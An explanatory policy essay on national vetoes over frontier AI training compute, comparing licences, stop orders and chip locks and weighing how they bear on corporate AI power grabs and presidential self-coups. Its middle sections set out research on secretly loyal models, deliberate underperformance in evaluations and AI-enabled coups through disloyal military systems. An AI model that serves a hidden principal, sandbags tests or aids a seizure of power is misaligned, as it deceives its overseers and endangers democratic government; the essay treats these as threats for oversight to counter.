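# National governments as holders of a veto over privately run frontier AI computing

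## What it means for a government to hold a key to frontier computing

Companies build the most capable AI models by running enormous computing jobs in data centres. The government of the country where a data centre stands, the host government, holds a key to this computing if such a job cannot start or continue without its consent. A statute can create a key, and in principle so can a circuit on a chip. One argument for a key is that it would let the public stop a company whose leaders meant to use AI to seize power. One argument against it is that the person or body in the government that decides whether to consent, the keyholder, gains some control over a technology that a head of government might also want to use to seize power.

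### Why large training runs are few and visible

A model acquires its abilities in training, when computers process large amounts of text, images and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Compute is the computing power this takes, measured in operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A frontier training run is one large enough to produce one of the most capable models of its day. Legislators who need a numerical threshold often choose 10^26 operations. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a summary of a US Senate bill, gives that figure as the bill's threshold for "advanced" AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of that threshold.

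A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy roughly 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a little over three months. The H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and this estimate assumes that the run achieves 40 per cent of that peak.

Very few organisations can pay for a frontier training run. In September 2024, Belfield expected these runs to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions. He thought regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies worldwide, made up of the largest technology firms and the AI developers in partnership with them, and he expected each to manage only one or two such runs a year. Where a developer rents its machines, a government's veto can apply to either the developer or the owner of the data centre.

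*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Thousands of chips drawing a lot of power are hard to hide, their owner can deny people access to them, their operations can be counted, and a handful of firms dominate their production. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review of 20 control mechanisms, reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from power draw, network traffic and similar signals when the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested this method against an operator who disguises the work.

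The advantage shrinks over time. Algorithms improve each year, so reaching a given level of ability takes less compute. Ansari notes that start-ups already train models of up to 10 billion parameters (small by frontier standards) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Sastry and colleagues expect the best model at any given time to keep needing the most compute, as long as greater scale keeps improving results. If they are right, a government holding a key would keep control over frontier models but gradually lose control over less capable ones.

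### A licence, a stop order and a lock

Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's consent before it begins a run. Belfield sketched how such a system could develop from milder duties. Companies would first notify the government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment as well, and eventually have to wait for approval, as people who launch rockets or conduct certain high-risk biological experiments already do. The application would contain a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence about the abilities the developer expects, its information security and its plans for testing. The run could not begin unless the regulator was satisfied. A company that rejected the arrangement could lose the right to accumulate advanced chips.

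Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call a government veto over frontier AI computing "approval regulation". They apply the term to training a model, releasing its weights and providing access to it over the internet. They base the approach on the US agencies that certify aircraft, approve drugs and license nuclear reactors, and conclude that an American version would need a new act of Congress.

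As of mid-October 2026, Congress had passed no federal AI law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Existing compulsory licences cover exports of advanced chips, and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* describes a November 2026 rule that extends them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. These licences control where a chip may go, but not what its owner trains on it. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting on developers of models above 10^25 operations, but it does not require prior government consent. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closer to requiring consent, though press accounts of it differ. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission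 to Train AI Models*, describes a permit to work on advanced AI at all, while the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a pause on development and then federal approval before deployment.

Under a stop order, the company submits nothing beforehand. Instead, an official or a judge must learn that a run is under way, decide that it is unlawful or dangerous, and tell the developer or the data centre's owner to halt it. Belfield would have governments halt frontier runs that break the rules, for instance by failing to notify, and punish those responsible. Where the developer rents its machines, the order can go to the cloud company, which can already suspend customers. Ansari rates this as deployable today, but it does not reach a developer that owns its machines. Because a stop order comes after training has begun, the company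 keeps a partly trained model.

The US government has used a related power. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reports. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the legal basis was export control and the suspension lasted from 12 to 30 June. The measure cut off access to finished models but did not restrict training. The FRONTIER Act, a pending House bill, would similarly let the government halt deployment.

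A technical lock does not depend on the company's obedience. In the version Sastry and colleagues describe, a small processor on each AI chip holds a digitally signed certificate. The company must periodically apply to a regulator to renew it, and the regulator can refuse. If the certificate expires, the chip stops or slows down. Ansari reviews two more detailed designs. One places thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. When the allowance reaches zero, the block disables the circuitry it guards. The other design cuts an unlicensed chip's performance to 1 per cent of its normal level.

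Neither design exists as a working product for governing AI. Ansari classes hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari also cites an estimate that comparable on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, followed by another four years before enough data centres use the new chips. A programme that began in 2026 would therefore take effect between late 2031 and 2034.

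In late 2026 the practical work focused on locating chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a program that runs on customers' servers, covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips by the end of November, but World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* points out that it is not a remote off-switch. The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, would make location verification compulsory. In early December congressional leaders cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes that the act would not let anyone disable a chip found in the wrong place. It also reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence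 before connecting. That would control whether a chip could operate, but controlling a particular training run would require more.

### Digital votes and vetoes

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence", a paper by Sastry and 18 co-authors, suggests dividing the "start switch" for the riskiest computing jobs among several parties, or giving it to a third party, and letting the holders cast digital votes and vetoes. Under a multisignature protocol, each party would sign a description of the job with a secret code that only it holds, and modified chips would begin work only after verifying every signature. The paper names government regulators, independent auditors and an international body as possible holders. It compares the arrangement to permissive action links, which prevent one person from unlocking a nuclear weapon alone.

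They called the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. They also saw that requiring several parties to sign prevents any one of them from launching a dangerous run, but lets each signatory block a run that all the others want. The scheme therefore "could concentrate enormous power in the hands of every party" with a veto. They added that well-meant vetoes have blocked desirable projects elsewhere, including some that would have served the veto's own purpose.

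When a national government holds the only key, a run needs the consent of both the company and the government. However, the cryptography does not prevent one person within the government from controlling the signature.

Signatories also need to know what they are signing, but the relevant details of a run are often trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues hoped that zero-knowledge proofs, mathematical methods for proving a claim without revealing the data behind it, might help. Ansari cites work that finds them too inefficient at the scale of frontier training, and gives multiparty control of training runs the lowest of four readiness ratings, "speculative". No prototype exists, and nobody has settled how to choose the signatories or what the chips should do when a signatory fails to respond.

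### From refusing to directing

A government that can only stop a run has less power than one that can order what a company trains, for whom and for what use. Sastry and colleagues draw a similar line between enforcement, which makes people comply with rules, and allocation, which influences "which AI systems are built, when, and by whom". A key looks like a tool of enforcement, and its advocates can fairly say that a veto is modest compared with nationalising the AI industry.

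The trouble with a veto is that its holder can also attach conditions to approval. In January 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department began to consider licences for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, where it had previously presumed denial. Applicants must certify that the exports will not materially delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity away from American users, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The government made priority for American customers a condition of the licence, so it did not have to order anyone to put them first.

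A government can also direct companies by refusing permits, even if it attaches no conditions to the ones it grants. Suppose three companies apply to train comparable models and the government turns down two. It has decided who will own the most capable system in the country without giving the remaining company any instructions. If its reasons were political, this is selective refusal, and the other companies will infer from it what earns a permit.

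A technical lock makes it even easier for a government to extend its veto beyond the original purpose. Sastry and colleagues envisage a regulator that sends chips new rules on permitted uses through software updates. A regulator that used these updates to block runs above a certain size might later use them to block runs for all but approved customers. Requiring renewal adds leverage, since a monthly certificate gives the government twelve chances a year to ask for something in return.

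A veto still differs from a power to compel. A company can reject the government's conditions and give up the run, and a veto alone cannot make engineers build a system they do not want to build. How much this protects a company depends on what it would lose by giving up the run. A company that has spent billions of dollars on machines that now stand idle will find it hard to hold out.

### Corporate power grabs and self-coups

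In a corporate power grab, the leaders of an AI company use its systems to take illegitimate control of a state or to escape the state's control. Sanders and Casar have brought a version of this fear to Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban, among other systems, any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The bill defines these systems by what they can do, but a power grab also depends on who commands them. A key would affect this danger in one way, by requiring the company to get outside consent before it trains a stronger system than the ones it already has.

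In a self-coup, a leader who took office lawfully unlawfully removes the limits on their power. Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, did so in 1992 when he dissolved Congress with the army's support. Such a leader needs other people's cooperation, and AI systems that did the work of officials or soldiers could reduce that need. A president who controls the keyholder could obtain these systems by approving only companies willing to serve him. Sastry and colleagues warned more generally that control over compute can "entrench authoritarian regimes".

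### Three questions for every keyholder

Who holds the key largely determines whether it protects against the company without giving the president more power. Three questions help to compare the possible holders.

A keyholder's independence depends partly on who can dismiss them. An official whom the head of government can fire at will may have sole authority on paper, but if one is fired over a decision, the next may be reluctant to decide the same way. Executive capture, in which the head of government gains effective control of a body meant to decide independently, can therefore happen without any change in the law. The usual defence is removal protection, a rule that allows dismissal only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. Its strength depends on the courts' willingness to enforce it.

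Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on compute figures self-reported by companies, with no independent technical means of checking them. A keyholder in that position may permit a run it should have stopped because the company concealed something, or stop a harmless one because an interested party supplied an alarming story. Access to the data centre and the developer's staff makes both errors less likely, and it also gives the keyholder knowledge it could use to direct the work.

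The form of the key determines what happens when the government does nothing. Under a licence, a computing run cannot start without approval, unless the statute treats silence as approval after a deadline. Under a stop order, a run can continue until the government orders it to stop. If the chips have a lock with an allowance that runs down, they eventually shut off unless the government renews the allowance. A president who leaves a commission's seats empty, or a legislature that cannot agree, may therefore halt the whole industry or leave it uncontrolled without ever issuing a decision.

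## What a government veto can and cannot stop a company from doing

### The corporate route to power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the most detailed account of a corporate power grab in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought. They assume AI that is far more capable than today's and better than top human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning political strategy. They make no claim about how many executives would want to seize power, and they think the most likely plotter would start with a more modest goal. Their account can be divided into five steps.

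A company could train a model well ahead of its rivals' models. Davidson and colleagues expect such leads to grow once AI systems can do AI research, because the first company to reach that point can use its systems to develop their successors. They cite an estimate of a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. Where training requires a licence, the government can refuse to let a company train such a model if the run would exceed the legal threshold.

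Once a training run is over, the company's leaders can keep the model for themselves by calling it too dangerous for the public, limiting employees' access on security grounds and exempting themselves from the limits. As AI systems replace researchers, fewer people are left inside the company to object or alert outsiders. A veto over training has no effect at this stage unless the government set conditions on access to the model when it consented to the training run.

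Next, the leaders direct their AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the following generation, which builds the same loyalty into its successor, and so on. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as a case where someone has intentionally caused a model to advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed it. The veto has some effect here because each generation that takes a large training run needs fresh consent, which gives officials an occasion to look for tampering. However, they cannot tell from the size of a run whom the model will serve.

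The disloyal systems then spread into government and the armed forces. The company may sell them directly, or defence contractors may use its models to design weapons and unknowingly pass on the loyalty. Finally, the leaders order military systems to disobey their commanders. They might not need many systems to do this. Davidson and colleagues point out that 60 troops were enough to depose the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. In another version, the company builds factories and general-purpose robots, and uses them to make drones when the government tries to break the company up. A training licence does not apply to buying software, commanding drones or running a factory.

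The evidence that secret loyalties are possible has grown since that report. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues judged that AI deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very difficult to slip a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), report that developers can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models, and that these loyalties survive audits in which the auditor sees only the model's answers. They also describe a widely used model that consulted one particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, which shows a leaning towards that person but falls far short of plotting for an owner.

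Insiders are the best placed to do this. *AI Integrity* (2026) compares possible attackers and finds that insiders have direct access to training machines and data, whereas terrorists would have to plant material in public datasets. It lists one person's limited access and expertise as an insider's main constraint, but a chief executive with an AI workforce would not have those limits.

### The case for refusing the run

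Employees can resign and a board can dismiss an executive, but when both stand by the leadership of a large company, only the state can compel it from within the country. The state's ordinary tools are slow. Davidson and colleagues note that American antitrust cases often take years, that a monopoly is legal in the United States if the firm has not behaved anti-competitively, and that a chief executive could hide the company's size behind subsidiaries and use political influence to delay new laws. They also cite research finding that it is often much easier to block a political decision than to start one. A licence requirement shifts that advantage to the government, because the company then needs a government decision before it can proceed.

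Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* bases its argument on Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic built in 2026 that could reportedly find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic alone decided to withhold the model from general release and give access to a handful of infrastructure providers. No government could have stopped the company from releasing it generally. The article proposes, among other measures, that governments license training runs above a set amount of compute. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 later showed that Washington can compel such a company, but the models already existed by then.

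The main attraction of a veto over training is that it lets a government act before the model exists. An official who intervenes later may face a company that already has a model better than any person at hacking and strategy. Officials also have some basis for acting early. Caputo (2025) observes that regulators can track which companies are buying more chips and energy, and can roughly predict what a training run will produce by using scaling laws, the statistical relationships between what goes into a run and how capable the resulting model is.

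A refusal can also keep executives who have no plan to seize power from getting an easy opportunity to do so. Davidson and colleagues suspect that many people would attempt it only if they had such an opportunity, so denying it could prevent most attempts.

All of this assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the decisive capability requires a large new training run within the government's territory and that the government will recognise that the run could produce it.

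### Capability without a new large run

A licensing law governs training runs that begin after it takes effect, so it would not affect Mythos Preview or any other model already trained. Just Security reports that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement. Once a developer has published a model's weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025, nobody can withdraw them.

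A company can also get more from a model it already has by running it for longer. Using more inference compute, the computing power that runs a finished model, lets the model reason at greater length or try many answers and keep the best. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, solved about 20 per cent of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam with little inference compute and about 80 per cent with a lot, according to figures that Davidson and colleagues cite. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, write that the smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though they think it very unlikely that its training reached 10^26 operations.

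In *Beyond Training*, a companion to the hardware review, Ansari (2026) illustrates the possible size of the effect with a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers at once, but might take only 10^24 in one that makes up the difference with more computing at inference. Ansari finds no obligation tied to inference in the EU's threshold, the revoked US executive order of 2023 or the UK's voluntary code. However, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many of these techniques reach a plateau beyond which extra computing doesn't help. It suggests a second threshold of perhaps 10^24 operations for models given additional training that lets them benefit from running longer. This would cover more of the dangerous models, but also many more developers.

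Better algorithms also weaken any fixed compute threshold. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. The pace could rise sharply if AI systems take over the research, and a legislature that revises its threshold every few years would then be too late. This is also the situation in which Davidson and colleagues expect one company to pull ahead.

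If progress continues to depend mainly on ever larger training runs, a government's refusal keeps a company from getting much further ahead. The most serious weakness in the case for the veto is that a company might instead make the decisive advance in software on machines it already owns, in which case a refusal may only slow it down.

### Changing a model after approval

Developers usually train a model in a main run, called pre-training, and then adjust its behaviour with further training, known as fine-tuning or post-training. According to Ansari's hardware review, fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. Whether a government has any say over the later stages depends on how the law counts compute.

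Suppose a law requires consent once training exceeds 10^26 operations, and a company later modifies its model with 1 per cent as much compute as the original run used. The table compares a model whose original run exceeded the threshold with one whose original run fell just below it.

| Training | Rule that counts each run separately | Rule that adds runs together |
|---|---|---|
| Original run of 1.2 × 10^26 | Consent needed | Consent needed |
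| Modification of 1.2 × 10^24 | No consent needed | Consent needed (total 1.212 × 10^26) |
| Original run of 9.95 × 10^25 | No consent needed | No consent needed |
| Modification of 9.95 × 10^23 | No consent needed | Consent needed (total about 1.005 × 10^26) |

If each run is counted separately, modifying the larger model takes only 1/83 of the compute that requires consent. A company could make eighty such modifications, using nearly another 10^26 operations in total, without the regulator hearing of any of them. The smaller model would never come before the regulator. Adding the runs together closes both gaps, and the EU's AI Act already counts training compute cumulatively.

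The cumulative rule would put a heavy burden on companies. Davidson and colleagues point out that technical staff fine-tune models all the time in the course of research, and once a model is over the threshold, every adjustment would need an application. A law could exempt small changes, but the compute a change uses is a poor guide to how much it matters. Davidson and colleagues warn that any fine-tuning could produce a model that acts against its original rules, so a regulator that approved everything under 1 per cent might approve a change that installed a secret loyalty.

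A compute threshold also requires a decision about which compute to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to generate artificial training data, or compute lost when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all the compute spent running it might count as training. These choices matter more now because, according to estimates they report, post-training takes 10 to 20 per cent of the total, up from about 1 per cent. They also imagine a licensed model discovering a much more efficient design, which the company then uses to train a new model below the threshold. It is unclear whether the new model should count as a descendant of the licensed one.

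### Use inside the company

Companies use their models internally for months before selling them. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had not released it by April 2025, when Davidson and colleagues published their report. If AI speeds up AI research, a head start of a few months could grow enormous.

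The danger of a corporate power grab arises when a company uses a model internally, after a training licence has stopped applying. Some proposed remedies would apply only later, at release. A Just Security article favours a power to pause deployment, partly because it would not restrict training, testing or refinement. The regulator would test a model when the developer wanted to make it broadly available. Leaders who wanted exclusive access would never ask to do that, so the regulator could never use the power. Whether the FRONTIER Act's deployment ban has the same weakness depends on the bill's definitions.

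Existing law does little more to restrain companies. When Davidson and colleagues wrote their report, they found no requirement to disclose publicly what internal models could do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, require developers to disclose frontier capabilities. Neither lets a regulator halt deployment, according to Just Security. The EU's AI Act covers internal use with narrow exceptions, but Ansari's *Beyond Training* cites research finding that nobody has worked out how the Act's duties apply to the everyday running of a model.

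### Work abroad and work spread over several sites

A national veto covers only computing inside the country's borders. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that many countries need to adopt oversight of data centres, because AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker rules. An American company that was refused consent at home might train its models in a country that wants the investment, perhaps an undemocratic one. The US government could still threaten the company's staff, assets and chip supply, but that power is separate from the veto.

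A compute threshold can miss a large training run that is split across several sites. If a developer rents machines from three cloud companies and uses 4 × 10^25 operations at each, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, but no single company has hosted a run above the threshold. Technical change is making runs easier to split. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, needs less communication between machines than earlier training methods did. Reinforcement learning is also the main way developers now teach models to benefit from inference compute. Frontier pre-training is still hard to split across sites, so this gap matters more for post-training.

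### A regulator that depends on the company

A government can veto only the runs it knows about, and much of what it knows comes from the companies. Heim and colleagues warn that self-reports may become less reliable as companies gain more reason to obscure their results. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that companies do not necessarily track the exact compute used in training, so even honest reports may be inaccurate.

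Heim and colleagues propose cloud companies as a second source of information. From billing records and basic technical data, a cloud company can probably tell whether a customer is training a model and how much compute the work has consumed. Without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot determine what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. The check is weakest for some leading developers, where it matters most, because they own their data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the owners. The second source then has the same interests as the developer.

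Test results can also mislead a regulator. Davidson and colleagues suggest that company leaders could instruct a secretly loyal model to underperform deliberately when outsiders evaluate it. The regulator would then approve the model's successor based on a report that appeared honest.

A company can also gain influence over the regulator. Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, can begin when the agency relies on the industry's expertise, even without bribery. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two open sets of guidelines on how to count compute, and the first came from the Frontier Model Forum, a body formed by major technology companies. A regulator with few specialists may adopt such guidelines for lack of alternatives. In Europe, according to work that Ansari cites in *Beyond Training*, the AI Act leaves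 important parts of the definition of risk to private actors. In October 2026, CNA reported that Anthropic was pitching its own safety bill to American lawmakers. Offering a draft is ordinary lobbying and may produce a good law, but it lets the regulated company make the first proposal for what the government can block.

If a company captured the regulator, the veto could aid the kind of power grab it was meant to stop. Davidson and colleagues point out that a leading company could lobby for restrictions on its competitors, perhaps on grounds of national security. If the regulator approved the leader's runs and refused its rivals', the leader would have exclusive access by law. The government might then depend on that company for its own defences, which would make it harder to refuse the company later. According to Just Security, Washington already depends on Anthropic in this way, even though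 the administration was openly at odds with the company.

### Regulating companies instead of runs

Many of these gaps arise because the law regulates individual training runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. Their illustrative statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The law would then cover all of the developer's risky activities, including how it guards its algorithms, screens staff and uses models internally. It would apply whether an advance came from a large training run, a better algorithm or running a model for longer.

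Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking. A drug does not change after it leaves the factory, so the law can approve it as a product, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. American law therefore regulates many banks as institutions. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten, and they expect the nature and spending of these companies to change more slowly than the technology. Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways of treating connected firms as one, and evasion would be easy to notice in such a small group. They concede that their approach would miss dangerous models from smaller firms if dangerous capabilities spread widely.

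LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments sent to a state advisory group three months earlier, argues instead that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, are preferable for now to developer-based thresholds. LawAI says a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and matched to the risk in question, and that compute meets those tests best despite its flaws. It accepts that any figure will go out of date and wants definitions that officials can revise quickly. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, would define frontier models by what they can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a company could then avoid regulation by not investigating its models' capabilities.

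A government can use annual spending to identify the companies that need watching, but it cannot usefully veto a budget. A veto has to apply to a particular event, such as the start of a large training run, which a data-centre owner can detect as it happens. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard combining the two approaches as sensible, for example through a rule that covers the whole company once it has trained one model above 10^26 operations. Such a law could keep the veto for large runs and give the government continuous powers to inspect everything else. The veto would remain a partial safeguard, and the government would have to use inspections to deal with most of the later steps in a power grab.

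### Powers that would close the gaps

Inspecting internal use would address three of the gaps: existing models, running models for longer, and the months before release. Davidson and colleagues want companies to share who is using their systems, for what purpose and with how much compute. An inspector with those records could notice that a chief executive had reserved a large share of the machines for private projects. Ansari's *Beyond Training* finds that 15 of 20 mechanisms for overseeing inference already rest on technology in commercial use. However, they are ready only if the operator cooperates, and leaders planning a power grab would not. Inspectors would therefore need direct access to the machines and independent records of compute use to compare with the company's account. A head of government who wanted to seize power would also find that access valuable.

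Audits for secret loyalties would address modifications to approved models, provided the auditors could see more than the model's answers. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. The teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Kwon and colleagues argue that auditors also benefit because a secret loyalty favours specific people. Auditors can begin with the few who could have ordered one and test whether the model treats them differently.

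A regulator could use a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a model's weights, to tell when a new audit is due. The code changes if anyone alters the weights. If the regulator stored it at approval and later checked it against the model in use, it could detect even a tiny modification without reviewing every experiment in the company. The fingerprint would not show whether the change was harmful. Internal security alone is also not enough. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) says such security aims to prevent unauthorised or secret edits to weights, data and training machines, but in a corporate power grab the person who authorises edits may be the one corrupting the model. Davidson and colleagues therefore want controls that bind even the most senior executives, with separate teams responsible for different stages of training.

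These audits would become less reliable as one company pulled ahead. An auditor with weaker AI might miss what a stronger system had hidden, and the auditor could not trust the leader's own systems to check themselves. Several companies of similar ability could check one another's models, which is a reason for a government not to use its veto in a way that leaves only one such company.

To track developers that spread work over several sites, the government would need to require data-centre owners to report each developer's use, so that the regulator can add it up. The 2023 executive order had planned identity checks and reports for foreign customers, and Heim and colleagues would extend them to large domestic customers. Overseeing work done abroad requires agreements with other governments. To guard against dependence and capture, Davidson and colleagues recommend building technical expertise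 in both the executive and the legislature, and sharing information with representatives of all major parties. A company would then have to mislead several groups of specialists with different political interests.

Better algorithms are the hardest gap to close because inspectors cannot confiscate ideas. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company might have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, whatever technique produces the gain. A legislature could go further and require government consent for such decisions. The company would still be the first to judge whether a gain was substantial, so the rule would work only if inspectors could challenge that judgement.

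Government buyers are responsible for keeping disloyal AI systems from spreading into the state. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces obtain AI from several independent developers and that no single person be able to command enough of it to stage a coup. Buying from several contractors would not be enough if all of them had used the same company's AI to design their products.

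## How the same veto can help a head of government seize power

Any power that lets a government restrain an AI company is also available to a president or prime minister who controls the officials exercising it. Such a leader already commands an army and a civil service, but the difficulty in seizing power has always been getting soldiers and officials to take part in something illegal.

### Why a self-coup needs so many people

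A leader who wants to close a parliament needs soldiers to block the doors, officers to pass on the order and officials to keep the state running afterwards. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan or work slowly. John Chin and Joseph Wright, political scientists who compile data on coups, write in Asia Times that most self-coups that fail do so because military and party elites defect, and that soldiers may defect when large crowds protest against the takeover.

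Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this obstacle. Robots and drones could fully replace soldiers, and their developers could train them to put one person's orders above everything else. A head of state can openly claim this loyalty as part of the job. In one of their scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first, so the robots later obey some of his orders illegally.

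In another scenario, a popular president installs AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they put his directives first, with minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let him continue. Davidson and colleagues worry most about such systems replacing officials in bodies meant to check the executive, like electoral commissions.

Two more of their scenarios begin with control over AI development. In one, a president and a few officials keep the best hacking systems to themselves while the army automates. When the legislature resists him, the president hacks the army's robots, disables some and uses the others to impose martial law. In the other, a head of state cites national security to put all frontier development under a new agency, and gains sole use of a huge AI workforce skilled in political strategy, persuasion and law. His party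 wins by landslides and he prosecutes opponents selectively. He then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power, takes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

Davidson and colleagues offer these stories as illustrations, without assigning them probabilities. The last one seems closest to present technology, since it depends on software and on institutions that give way gradually.

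### How often leaders try, and how often they succeed

*Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced Colpus, a dataset of coups since the Second World War that records who carried them out and what they wanted. By December 2024, a forthcoming version listed 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the previous ten years. The dataset counts a self-coup when a leader takes or sponsors illegal action against others in the regime, such as the courts or parliament, to stay in office longer or gain power. Chin and Wright report that more than four in five of these attempts succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups.

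That success rate is high partly because leaders who expect to fail usually do not try. Only about nine of the 46 failed, so there is little evidence about what stops a self-coup. Only one leader in the dataset stayed in office for more than a year after failing. Peru's legislature removed Pedro Castillo in December 2022, after his attempt failed.

Other counts differ because their compilers define the event differently. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, including those by unelected leaders, and found large discrepancies among existing datasets. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois covers coups of every kind from 1945 to early 2026, with 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. About 54 per cent of those that got beyond planning succeeded. Its researchers define an auto-coup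 as a chief executive using "illegal or extra-legal means" to take extraordinary powers, seize those of another branch or make that branch powerless.

Sources differ in how they classify the events surrounding the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The Cline Center (2022) eventually classified the attack as both an attempted auto-coup and an attempted coup by dissidents. Chin and Wright also list a self-coup attempt by Donald Trump, but they base it on his pressure on local officials and Vice President Mike Pence to overturn the election result.

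These counts mostly exclude slower methods. *Incumbent takeovers* introduces a broader dataset of leaders expanding their own power, with 495 cases in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. Chin and Wright do not count Evo Morales's 2017 extension of his term limits in Bolivia as a self-coup, because the legislature and courts approved it. They would probably also exclude a president who used a licensing law to favour one AI company, at least until he did something plainly illegal. The figures on self-coups therefore describe the final step, whereas a captured veto would have most of its effect earlier.

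### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea's failed martial law is the best-documented recent case of a legislature stopping a self-coup. Yoon Suk Yeol, a former prosecutor general, won the presidency in 2022 by less than one percentage point, and his party lacked a majority in the National Assembly. According to GIGA (2025), a German research institute, he put alumni of his high school into key posts in the army, police, intelligence service and prosecutor's office. Planning for martial law had begun by March 2024. From July, opposition lawmakers challenged his military appointments and speculated that he was preparing to declare it.

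President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea at 10.27 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, and placed the media under military control, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*. Special forces secured the offices of the National Election Commission. Other troops went to the Assembly, and military intelligence units were assigned to arrest prominent opposition legislators.

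The troops mobilised late. Lee Jae-myung, the opposition leader, livestreamed himself rushing to the building and called on citizens to defend it. Civilians blocked soldiers from the main hall while lawmakers gathered inside. Just after 1 a.m., all 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to demand an end to martial law. According to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, Yoon backed down on television at roughly 4.30 a.m., six hours after declaring martial law.

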